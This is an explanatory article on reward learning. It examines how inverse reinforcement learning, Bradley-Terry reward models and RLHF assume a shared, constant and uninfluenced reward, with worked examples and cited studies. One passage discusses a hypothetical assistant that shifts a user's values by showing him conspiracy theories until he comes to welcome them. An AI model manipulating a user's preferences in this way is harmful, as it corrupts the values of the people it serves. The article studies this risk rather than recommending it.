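# Fixed-reward assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning, Bradley-Terry reward models and RLHF

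## Background: learning a reward from behaviour and comparisons

Reward learning estimates what people want from evidence they supply, such as demonstrations of a task or judgements about which of two results is better. The estimate is a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing a system might do. Training then pushes the system towards behaviour with high numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from a record of someone acting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers it mostly from comparisons. Developers use RLHF to turn language models, which begin as predictors of text, into assistants that follow instructions.

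Engineers use these methods because writing a reward by hand is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving. A good driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians and much else. Both researchers could drive, but they did not believe they could state the right weights. Methods that recover such weights from data usually assume that a single set of weights exists and stays the same while people supply the data and while others use the result. Many theorems depend, or appear to depend, on this assumption.

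### Policies, rewards and regret

An assistant that can answer each question either briefly or in detail faces a series of choices, which is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Here the state is the conversation so far, the actions are the two kinds of answer, and the transition rule describes what the person is likely to ask next. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, for example answering in detail three times out of four. A policy's value is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

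The reward function normally contains unknown numbers, together called the reward parameter, θ. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features (measurable properties of what the system does), and θ is the list of weights. For example, the assistant's answers might have two features, brevity (1 for a short answer, 0 for a detailed one) and completeness (0 for a short answer, 1 for a detailed one). A person with θ = (0.1, 0.9) then gets a reward of 0.1 from a short answer and 0.9 from a detailed one.

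A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average. With γ = 0.9 and a conversation that never ends, the discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the three-in-four policy has feature expectations of (2.5, 7.5). Its value to this person is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7. Always answering in detail gives (0, 10) and a value of 9. Under a linear reward, two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value to the person, whatever the reward weights are. Much of inverse reinforcement learning relies on this fact.

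Regret is the reward a learner loses by not knowing θ at the start. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the reward an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. If the assistant answers 100 questions and gives this person 20 short answers, each losing 0.8 in reward, its regret is 20 × 0.8 = 16. Some regret is unavoidable, since the assistant has to try both kinds of answer to find out which is better. A good learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of questions, so its average regret per question shrinks towards zero.

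In the MDP as Chen and colleagues define it, both the transition rule and the reward function are "time-invariant". *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes a variant for tasks of fixed length in which each step has its own reward function. This variant can represent a person who wants detail in the first answer and brevity by the fifth, but not one who wants something different next month, because every conversation uses the same list of reward functions.

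### Estimating a reward from choices

People do not report rewards as numbers, so a learner needs a rule that connects rewards to what people do. For comparisons, the common rule is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one option to another is σ of the first option's reward minus the second's. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(3) is about 0.95, and σ(−3) is about 0.05. The person with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 should therefore choose the detailed answer with probability σ(0.8), or about 69% of the time.

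The learner has to infer rewards from choices. Suppose the person compares a short and a detailed answer ten times and picks the detailed one seven times. Let d be the unknown reward difference. The likelihood of a candidate value of d is the probability of the observed data under that value, here σ(d)⁷ × (1 − σ(d))³. The likelihood is about 0.0010 at d = 0 and reaches its maximum of about 0.0022 at d = 0.85. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the value that maximises the likelihood, so the estimate is 0.85. This is close to the true difference of 0.8 only by luck, since estimates from ten comparisons usually have larger errors.

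Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Rewards of 5.1 and 5.9 would produce the same choices as 0.1 and 0.9, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that when the reward is linear, fitting it to comparisons is logistic regression on differences between features.

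### Demonstrations, comparisons and interaction

Learning from demonstrations suits tasks that a person can perform. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outperforms it by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy for those weights, finds weights under which the expert beats both policies, and continues in this way until no weights leave the expert ahead by more than a small amount ε. If the expert is a librarian who answers in detail three times out of four, the final policy, which may be a mixture of several, has feature expectations close to (2.5, 7.5). This policy performs about as well as the librarian, even if the algorithm never finds the librarian's actual weights.

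Pairwise comparisons extend the method to tasks that people can judge but not perform, such as steering a robot with many joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to fit a neural network reward to the answers, trained a policy on that reward, and used the improved policy to generate new clips to compare. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better, and the Bradley-Terry model alone gives such mistakes a probability near zero.

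Both of these approaches treat the person as a source of data, whereas *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a player in a game with a robot. Both players act and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward parameters, θ. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. For example, a user might teach an assistant by writing "just the number, please", and the assistant might learn by asking how much background the user wants before it answers. The paper proves that performing a task as an expert would when working alone is, in general, not the best way to teach it. The paper defines θ as "static".

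In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, where people are more likely to choose options with more reward. Someone who presses the off switch, for example, has chosen to have the robot stop rather than carry on. The same reward function appears in the formula for every kind of feedback, so any assumption the formula includes about that function applies to all of them.

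### The three stages of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of RLHF for language models. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. In the running example, someone writes the answer the assistant should give, at the length it should be.

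To build the reward model, the team had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst, which gives a comparison for every pair. The team then trained this model, a second network that scores each response, by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. The labels were noisy, as the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Comparisons from the same ranking are also strongly correlated, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the comparisons together as separate data points. Keeping the comparisons from each prompt together in training stopped the overfitting.

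The last stage is policy optimization, in which reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases its score too hard will find its mistakes. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model from the supervised stage:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

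The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new probability distribution is from an old one. It is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. If the reference policy answers in detail half the time, a policy that does so three times in four has a divergence of 0.13, and one that always does so has a divergence of 0.69. The constant β sets how much the divergence lowers a policy's score. At β = 1, the three-in-four policy scores 0.70 − 0.13 = 0.57 and the always-detailed policy scores only 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21. At β = 0.1, the always-detailed policy scores higher, with 0.83 against 0.69.

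Each training episode in this stage is a single prompt and a single response. Liu and colleagues point out that many RLHF methods simplify the MDP in this way to a contextual bandit, where prompts arrive independently of one another. The objective excludes any effect a response has on the person or their next question.

Contractors preferred the output of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to that of GPT-3 about 85% of the time when the models were the same size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the broad suite of post-training techniques that developers have since built around this recipe. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the last two stages into one. The core of the recipe is still standard teaching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, introduces the subject through Bradley-Terry reward models and the KL penalty.

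### What a guarantee is

A guarantee, in this literature, is a theorem. If certain premises hold, then an estimate or a policy is within a stated error of the right one, usually with a stated probability. Abbeel and Ng proved a typical example. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and that the learner sees m sample runs of the expert's policy. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is worth at most ε less than the expert's, provided that

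m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

For the assistant, with two features, γ = 0.9, an error of 1 on a scale that runs to 10, and 95% confidence, the formula shows that about 1,750 conversations are enough. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number needed.

Guarantees about regret have the same form. Chen and colleagues analyse a learner that repeatedly picks whichever option has the highest plausible reward given the data so far. With A options and T rounds, its expected regret is at most 8√(A·T·log(T²/δ)), where δ is a setting of the algorithm. For two kinds of answer and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.5 per question over 10,000 questions and 0.06 over a million. The bound assumes, among other things, that the average reward of each option never changes.

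If the person's preferences change, the theorem no longer applies, but the method may still work. Suppose that halfway through 10,000 questions the person comes to prefer short answers as strongly as they once preferred detailed ones. An assistant that has settled on detail and never reconsiders loses 0.8 on each of the remaining 5,000 questions, or 4,000 in total. If the preference for detail instead weakens from a difference of 0.8 to one of 0.6, the detailed answer is still the better one and the same assistant loses nothing.

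If a proof's premise is false, the proof no longer applies, but the method may still work. Showing that the method fails requires a counterexample, a theorem that no method can get below some error, or an experiment. For example, standard proofs for reward models assume independent comparisons, and InstructGPT worked well even though its comparisons were not independent. Sometimes the loss from a false premise can also be bounded. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the chosen features, the learned policy loses at most an amount proportional to the largest discrepancy.

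A fixed reward can mean one that is the same for different people, one that doesn't change over time, or one that the system itself doesn't influence. The proofs of these theorems may use one of these assumptions without the others. The assumption is easy to miss because definitions seldom give it more than a word, such as "static" or "time-invariant", and often leave it unstated. The likelihood for the ten comparisons above uses a single d for all ten judgements, whether the person made them in one afternoon or over two years.

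## What a fixed reward assumes: five separate claims

A single d ignores the date of each judgement. It also ignores who made the judgement and which assistant that person had been using. All three might matter, so the reward in full is

r(x, y; i, t, π)

where x is the prompt, y the response, i the person, t the time and π the policy the person has been interacting with. A standard reward model learns only r(x, y). Three claims together justify the shorter form, and each deletes one argument:

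- Shared reward deletes the person: r(x, y; i, t, π) = r(x, y; j, t, π) for any two people i and j.
- Constant reward deletes the time: r(x, y; i, t, π) = r(x, y; i, t′, π) for any two times t and t′.
- Uninfluenced reward deletes the policy: r(x, y; i, t, π) = r(x, y; i, t, π′) for any two policies π and π′.

Two more claims concern the data and leave the reward alone. Let D(x, y, y′; t, π) be the probability that prompt x and responses y and y′ come up for comparison at time t under policy π. A fixed sampling distribution means that D(x, y, y′; t, π) = D(x, y, y′), which deletes the time and the policy from the choice of questions. Independent labels deletes the other labels. If ℓₖ is the label of comparison k, then

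P(ℓₖ | r, options, other labels) = P(ℓₖ | r, options)

Labels are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) only if both of these data claims hold and the labelling rule is constant. The labelling rule is the probability of each label for a given pair of options. It depends on the reward and on how the person turns the reward into a choice, so it can change while the reward stays the same.

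### Six test cases

Each case in this table changes one thing about the people or the prompts and leaves the rest alone.

| Case | Shared reward | Constant reward | Uninfluenced reward | Independent labels | Fixed sampling distribution | Constant labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators who disagree but never change | fails | holds | holds | holds, given each one's reward | holds | holds for each |
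| A user whose taste shifts with age | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| A user whose taste the assistant shifts | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| A tired annotator whose errors come in runs | holds | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds on average |
| A learner who demonstrates a task badly, then well | holds | holds | holds | usually fails | holds if the tasks repeat | fails |
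| New prompts judged by an unchanged rule | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails | holds |

Suppose Ana gets 0.8 more reward from a detailed answer than from a short one, and Ben gets 0.8 less. Ana then picks the detailed answer 69% of the time, and Ben picks it 31% of the time. If each supplies half the labels, the pooled estimate of the reward difference is zero, which is wrong for both of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, with more options, a Bradley-Terry fit to people who disagree ranks the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others.

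Whether Ana's and Ben's labels are independent depends on what the analyst conditions on. Ana's labels are independent of each other given her own reward, but not given only the pooled reward, because two labels from the same person agree 57% of the time instead of 50%. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) calls the missing information "persistent annotator identity". If a new annotator drawn at random judges each comparison, the labels are i.i.d. even though people still disagree, so i.i.d. labels do not imply a shared reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) interprets the model's randomness in this way, as the spread of biases in a population of annotators.

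Suppose one user prefers detail by 0.8 at age thirty and brevity by 0.8 at age sixty, and gives the same number of labels at each age. Without names and dates, this user's labels look exactly like Ana's and Ben's. An analyst needs both names and dates to tell whether the reward differs between people or changes over time.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates influence by the assistant with the example of Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. Bob values this at −100 at first, and at +100 once the material has persuaded him. His reward depends on the policy and, because persuasion takes time, it also changes over time. The claim that reward is constant over time and the claim that it is independent of the policy can still fail separately. Ageing can change a taste whatever the assistant does, while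 a user who has spent years with one assistant may have a settled taste that would have been different with another. That user's labels look constant until a developer trains a new policy on them and deploys it.

On some evenings, the tired annotator picks the left-hand answer for minutes at a time. If such evenings recur at a steady rate, the long-run odds of each label stay the same, but a careless label is more likely to be followed by another. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. As three students labelled the sentiment of tweets over several weeks, their runs of identical labels grew longer, most clearly for two of them.

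Correlated errors make an estimate less precise, whereas a persistent shift biases it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate the difference with hypothetical numbers. Suppose 1,000 annotators give one label each, working in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The labels then carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Suppose instead that stress raises the probability of picking a comforting answer by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels. The overall rate of picking comforting answers then rises by 3 points, whether or not the labels are correlated, and collecting more labels does not reduce this shift. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

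The link between reward and behaviour also changes as a person learns. Suppose someone picks the better of two answers with probability σ(c × 0.8), where 0.8 is the difference in reward and c grows with skill. At c = 0.25 this probability is 55%, and at c = 4 it is 96%. An observer who always assumes c = 1 will estimate a reward difference of 0.2 at first and 3.2 later, and will conclude that the preference grew sixteenfold when it stayed the same. A learner's choices are usually not independent either, because learners repeat what worked and their mistakes cluster. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies such people formally, using the example of a film viewer who samples many genres before settling on thrillers.

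A change in the mix of prompts can produce an equally misleading trend. Suppose a user prefers detail on medical questions and brevity on arithmetic, by a reward difference of 0.8 in each case. The user picks the detailed answer 61% of the time when 80% of the prompts are medical, and 39% of the time when 20% are. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls this "pure covariate drift", meaning that the inputs change while the rule linking them to labels does not. RLHF itself causes such drift, because the trained policy writes responses unlike those the annotators compared. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls the resulting error "reward shift", though the person's reward need not have changed.

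### A changed reward or a changed situation

In the table, tiredness causes errors but leaves the reward unchanged. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead write the reward as a function of the annotator's state. Both descriptions can fit the same labels, so someone has to decide what counts as a change of reward.

A person may ask for breakfast at eight and refuse it at nine. One reward function covers both answers if x records whether the person has eaten; otherwise, the reward seems to have changed within the hour. Carroll and colleagues call it debatable whether such cases are reward changes, and they think that changes of belief generally are not. But under their working definition, a person's reward function at a given moment is whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer then, so it includes any mood or belief that the method cannot separate out.

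The distinction determines how to use old labels. If the reward has changed, labels from last year describe what the person used to want. If only the person's hunger has changed, the old labels remain valid once the model includes hunger as an input. If the person held a false belief last year, the labels reflect both that belief and the reward, so the learner has to model both.

A difference in beliefs alone can reverse a choice. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two clips of its movements. One clip ends at the left edge of a grid. A person who thinks the edge is a dead end prefers the other clip, while a person who thinks the robot will reappear on the right, near the treasure, prefers the clip that ends at the edge. If the edge really is a dead end, a learner that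 assumes everyone knows this will infer that the second person values the edge for its own sake.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested how beliefs affect preferences in 138 people. One group watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen safe driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from the third. Still, the video plausibly changed what people expected of the car without changing how much they disliked crashes.

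Feedback also depends on context. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), users trained a virtual dog that followed a script. They tended to praise the first step of the last episode if the dog had behaved badly before, and to criticise it if the dog had behaved acceptably or well. The dog's policy therefore affected how users labelled its actions, although their goal for it presumably never changed.

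### Why behaviour may not settle the question

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. It proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. For example, someone who always picks the detailed answer may want detail and choose well, may want brevity but consistently choose the answer they like less, or may want neither and act from habit.

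More observation does not help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple explanations does not help either. Explaining the behaviour as habit is about as simple as any explanation can be, and the explanation that the person wants the opposite and chooses badly is about as simple as the true one.

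The same theorem applies when behavior changes. If a user switches from detailed to short answers in June, an observer can keep any reward function for the whole year and attribute the switch to the planner, or can usually keep the planner and attribute the switch to the reward.

Researchers get around this problem by making assumptions about how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy assume that a person scores a clip by its reward plus an estimate of what will follow. They also assume that some reward function represents the person's preferences over whole futures, and that the person judges every clip by imagining its continuation in the same consistent way. They prove that under these assumptions, any reward and estimate that fit the person's preferences between clips rank whole futures correctly, even if the person's beliefs are false. The theorem covers one reward and one set of beliefs,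 so if either changes, a learner would have to apply it separately to each period.

Evidence other than choices can help too. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and those who had watched a video of it crashing gave more negative answers. This supports the view that the video changed their beliefs.

Some cases remain unresolved even when an observer knows every reward value. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who does not want her digital trainer to nudge her into exercise when she is tired but welcomes the nudges once she is energised. The two examples are mathematically identical, but many people would call Diana's change a passing mood and Bob's a corruption of his values. They would have to base that distinction on something outside the model.

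### Whether there is a reward to hold fixed

Every claim except the fixed sampling distribution assumes that a person has a reward for each response before anyone asks about it. Psychologists have doubted this for decades, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people may choose one option but give a higher numerical rating to the one they rejected. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate. Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences when asked for them, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences.

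Having a constructed preference is different from having no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a "non-attitude", and they measure the instability of such answers in existing datasets. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a score of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

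A reward model can accommodate some constructed preferences. If someone picks option A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model represents this as a reward difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. But this difference depends on the particular mix of wordings and layouts as well as on the person, so redesigning the questionnaire may change the estimate even if the person stays the same.

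When a person has no opinion about the responses (a non-attitude), the claim that their reward is constant is neither true nor false, because they have no reward that could stay constant or change. The fitting procedure still produces an estimate. Random answers give an estimated reward difference near zero, as does real indifference between two good responses. If people with no opinion tend to pick the first response, and one kind of response always comes first, the model will learn a preference that nobody holds.

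How far this undermines RLHF depends on the task. Lambert makes the strongest claim in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that RLHF meets essentially none of the conditions under which a single utility function can represent someone's preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues are more cautious. They think people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they expect most trouble with ambiguous or value-laden questions.

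Annotators' inconsistency may not average out as ordinary noise would. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in one dataset the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. However, the scale itself could produce part of this gap, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

A better test is to ask the same person again at another time, with different wording, and check whether the answers predict what the person does. Even a stable answer may not mean what the researcher intended. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of consistency, and the resulting reward will consistently measure informativeness.

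## Inverse reinforcement learning: one reward behind every demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator has one reward, which every demonstration expresses. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of trajectories, which are records of the states someone visited and the actions they took. Four papers published between 2000 and 2008 expressed this idea in equations, and each uses a single parameter for all the data. If the demonstrator's reward changed along the way, the oldest method tends to return an obviously useless answer, while the other three return a plausible average.

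### Constraints on one reward vector

The oldest method comes from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) restate in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. Suppose an MDP has finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state. The reward function is then a vector r with one entry per state. Let P* be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The long-run values of the states under the expert's policy are (I − γP*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The expert is optimal exactly when no other action leads to states of higher value on average:

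(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

This line contains one inequality for each state and each alternative action, and the same r appears in all of them. Many reward vectors usually satisfy all the inequalities. Ng and Russell choose among these vectors by favouring those under which the expert's action beats the next-best one by a wide margin, and by penalising large entries.

Suppose the state records whether the last answer was short or detailed, and the user picks the style of the next one. If the user always picks detailed answers, the inequalities reduce to r(detailed) ≥ r(short). If the user switches to short answers in June, the later choices require r(short) ≥ r(detailed). Only a reward vector with two equal entries satisfies both inequalities, and the size penalty then sets both entries to zero.

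Zhu and colleagues describe the same collapse in a larger problem. A simulated snake crosses a 48 × 48 grid towards a single rewarded square, and each time it arrives, the reward jumps to another square at random. The reward jumped 48 times in a record of 2,022 moves. Zhu and colleagues point out that for demonstrations like these, Ng and Russell's constraints either have no solution or allow only a reward of zero everywhere. When they split the record at the known times of the jumps and solved for a separate reward in each piece, they recovered every reward location.

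Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for this method when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. With enough samples, the learner finds a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. The theorem requires some reward under which the expert's action is better than every alternative in every state by a margin of at least β > 0, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/β². No reward gives the user who switched in June a positive margin both before and after the switch, so the theorem cannot cover the combined record, however long it is.

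An engineer will at least notice a reward of zero, but can't tell from it what went wrong, because a demonstrator's occasional mistakes produce the same contradictions as a change in taste. Later methods tolerate mistakes by replacing the constraints with probabilities or averages, which also makes a change of reward harder to see.

### Likelihoods that share one reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior distribution over rewards and update it on each observed action. They assume that the expert's reward R is a single draw from the prior. The expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a, R)), where Q* is the total discounted reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. After k observations,

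P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

Every factor contains the same R. The result is a distribution over rewards, but each candidate is treated as the single reward behind the whole record of demonstrations.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward according to R, and that the expert's policy does not change over time or in response to earlier observations. The second assumption justifies multiplying the factors together. Because this assumption concerns behaviour, it can fail while the reward stays constant, for example when the demonstrator is still learning the task. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports evidence that treating a learner's policy as fixed harms the inference. Modelling the demonstrator as a learner was enough for good performance in most cases, even with the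 wrong parameters for the learning process. In several domains, learners revealed more about the reward than steady experts did, because their progress distinguished between rewards that fitted a steady expert's behaviour equally well.

Ramachandran and Amir also list the ability to combine evidence from several experts as an advantage of their method. Using a single R for all the experts adds the assumption that they share a reward.

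The likelihood is a product over observations, so shuffling them leaves the posterior unchanged. Suppose a user prefers detail by a reward difference of 0.8 for the first half of the record and brevity by 0.8 for the second half. Suppose also that α = 1, the prior is flat, and each choice affects only the current answer. The posterior for the difference then typically centres near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 after 100 choices and about 0.02 after 10,000. More data makes the learner more confident that the user is indifferent, even though after 10,000 choices the user's actual preference at any moment is about 40 standard deviations from the centre.

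Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path ζ is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where f_ζ lists the total of each feature along the path, θ · f_ζ multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Many distributions over paths reproduce the demonstrators' average features. This one has the highest entropy (it is the most spread out), so it expresses no preference among paths beyond what the features require.

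The path model differs from action-by-action choice when routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities at each junction gives one half to the route that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others.

To fit θ, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the sum of log P(ζ | θ) over all the demonstrated paths. θ has no subscript for the person or the date, so every path shares the same θ. The gradient of the sum is the difference between the demonstrated features and their expected value under the model. This difference is zero at the maximum, so a maximum-entropy learner reproduces the average features of whatever data it receives.

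### One set of costs for 25 taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours, driving at all times of day. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, cyclic or noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. They described each path by 22 counts, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns.

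From these trips the researchers learned one weight vector for all drivers, times and destinations, which they call the drivers' "collective utility function". They explicitly assume that the weights do not depend on the destination. They leave the time of day and the weather to future work, and give the example of a road that drivers avoid only at rush hour. If the features included the hour, one constant reward could explain such drivers, whose preferences otherwise seem to change during the day. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), describes a model whose utilities depend on context.

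The pooled weights predicted routes fairly well. Given the start and end of a test trip, the model's most likely path shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, and the other learning methods gave between 75% and 78%. These figures don't show how much accuracy is lost by pooling, because the other learning methods also used one set of weights for everyone, and the test trips came from the same fleet and the same 12 weeks. A fairer test of the assumption would be to fit separate weights for each driver or each period and check whether the predictions improve. Ziebart and colleagues suggest personalising route recommendations by observing a single user, which would drop the assumption that drivers share a reward but keep the assumption that a driver's reward stays constant.

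### Testing the Abbeel-Ng guarantee

In Abbeel and Ng's method, the pooling happens before any learning starts. They average the feature totals of all the demonstrated trajectories into one vector, μ_E, and the learned policy π has feature expectations μ(π) within a distance ε of it. The guarantee assumes one true set of weights, w*, and follows from a short chain of inequalities that holds for every w of length at most 1:

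|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The imitator therefore earns within ε of what the expert earns, even if the algorithm never recovers w*.

The guarantee compares the imitator with one expert under one reward. The following calculation is an illustration, absent from Abbeel and Ng's paper, of what happens when both vary. Divide the data into T equal periods in the same environment. In period t, the weights are w_t and the demonstrator's feature expectations are μ_t. The average of the μ_t is μ̄, and an imitator that has matched it perfectly produces μ̄ in every period. Then

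demonstrators' mean reward = (1/T) Σ w_t · μ_t

imitator's mean reward = (1/T) Σ w_t · μ̄

shortfall = (1/T) Σ w_t · (μ_t − μ̄)

If each demonstrator acts optimally for the reward of their period, the shortfall is never negative. A policy that picks one of the T periods at random at the start of each trajectory and copies that period's demonstrator has feature expectations μ̄, so each demonstrator could have produced μ̄ too. Since μ_t is optimal for w_t, w_t · μ_t is at least w_t · μ̄, and every term in the sum is zero or more. If the demonstrators are not optimal, the shortfall can be negative, because an average of past behaviour may earn more under the current reward than a demonstrator who chooses badly.

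Suppose the reward weights are (1, 0) in the first period and (0, 1) in the second, and the demonstrator devotes each period entirely to the feature that is rewarded. The demonstrator's feature expectations then equal the weights, so it earns 1 per period. An imitator that matches the average feature expectations, (1/2, 1/2), earns 1/2 per period, which is 1/2 less than the demonstrator. Collecting more demonstrations in the same proportions reduces ε but not this loss.

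In this example, no policy that ignores the date can earn more than 1/2 on average. If the first reward lasts for three periods and the second for one, however, matching average behaviour no longer maximises average reward. The imitator matches (3/4, 1/4) and earns 0.625 on average, while a policy that always pursued the first feature would earn 0.75.

The deviations μ_t − μ̄ add up to zero, so subtracting the average weights w̄ from each w_t leaves the total unchanged:

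shortfall = (1/T) Σ (w_t − w̄) · (μ_t − μ̄)

This is the covariance between what people want and what they do. It is zero when the weights are constant, the case Abbeel and Ng proved. It is also zero when the weights change but the behaviour does not, as when a user's preference for detail weakens without reversing. The subscript t can also stand for people, so the formula also covers taxi drivers with different tastes.

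Abbeel and Ng's own driving experiment avoids the problem by training on each driving style separately. One of the researchers demonstrated five styles in a simulator for two minutes each. The collision feature averaged 0 for the "nice" style and 0.117 for the "nasty" one, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible. An imitator trained on both together would aim for 0.058, which is too many collisions for the nice style and too few for the nasty one.

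### What survives a change of reward

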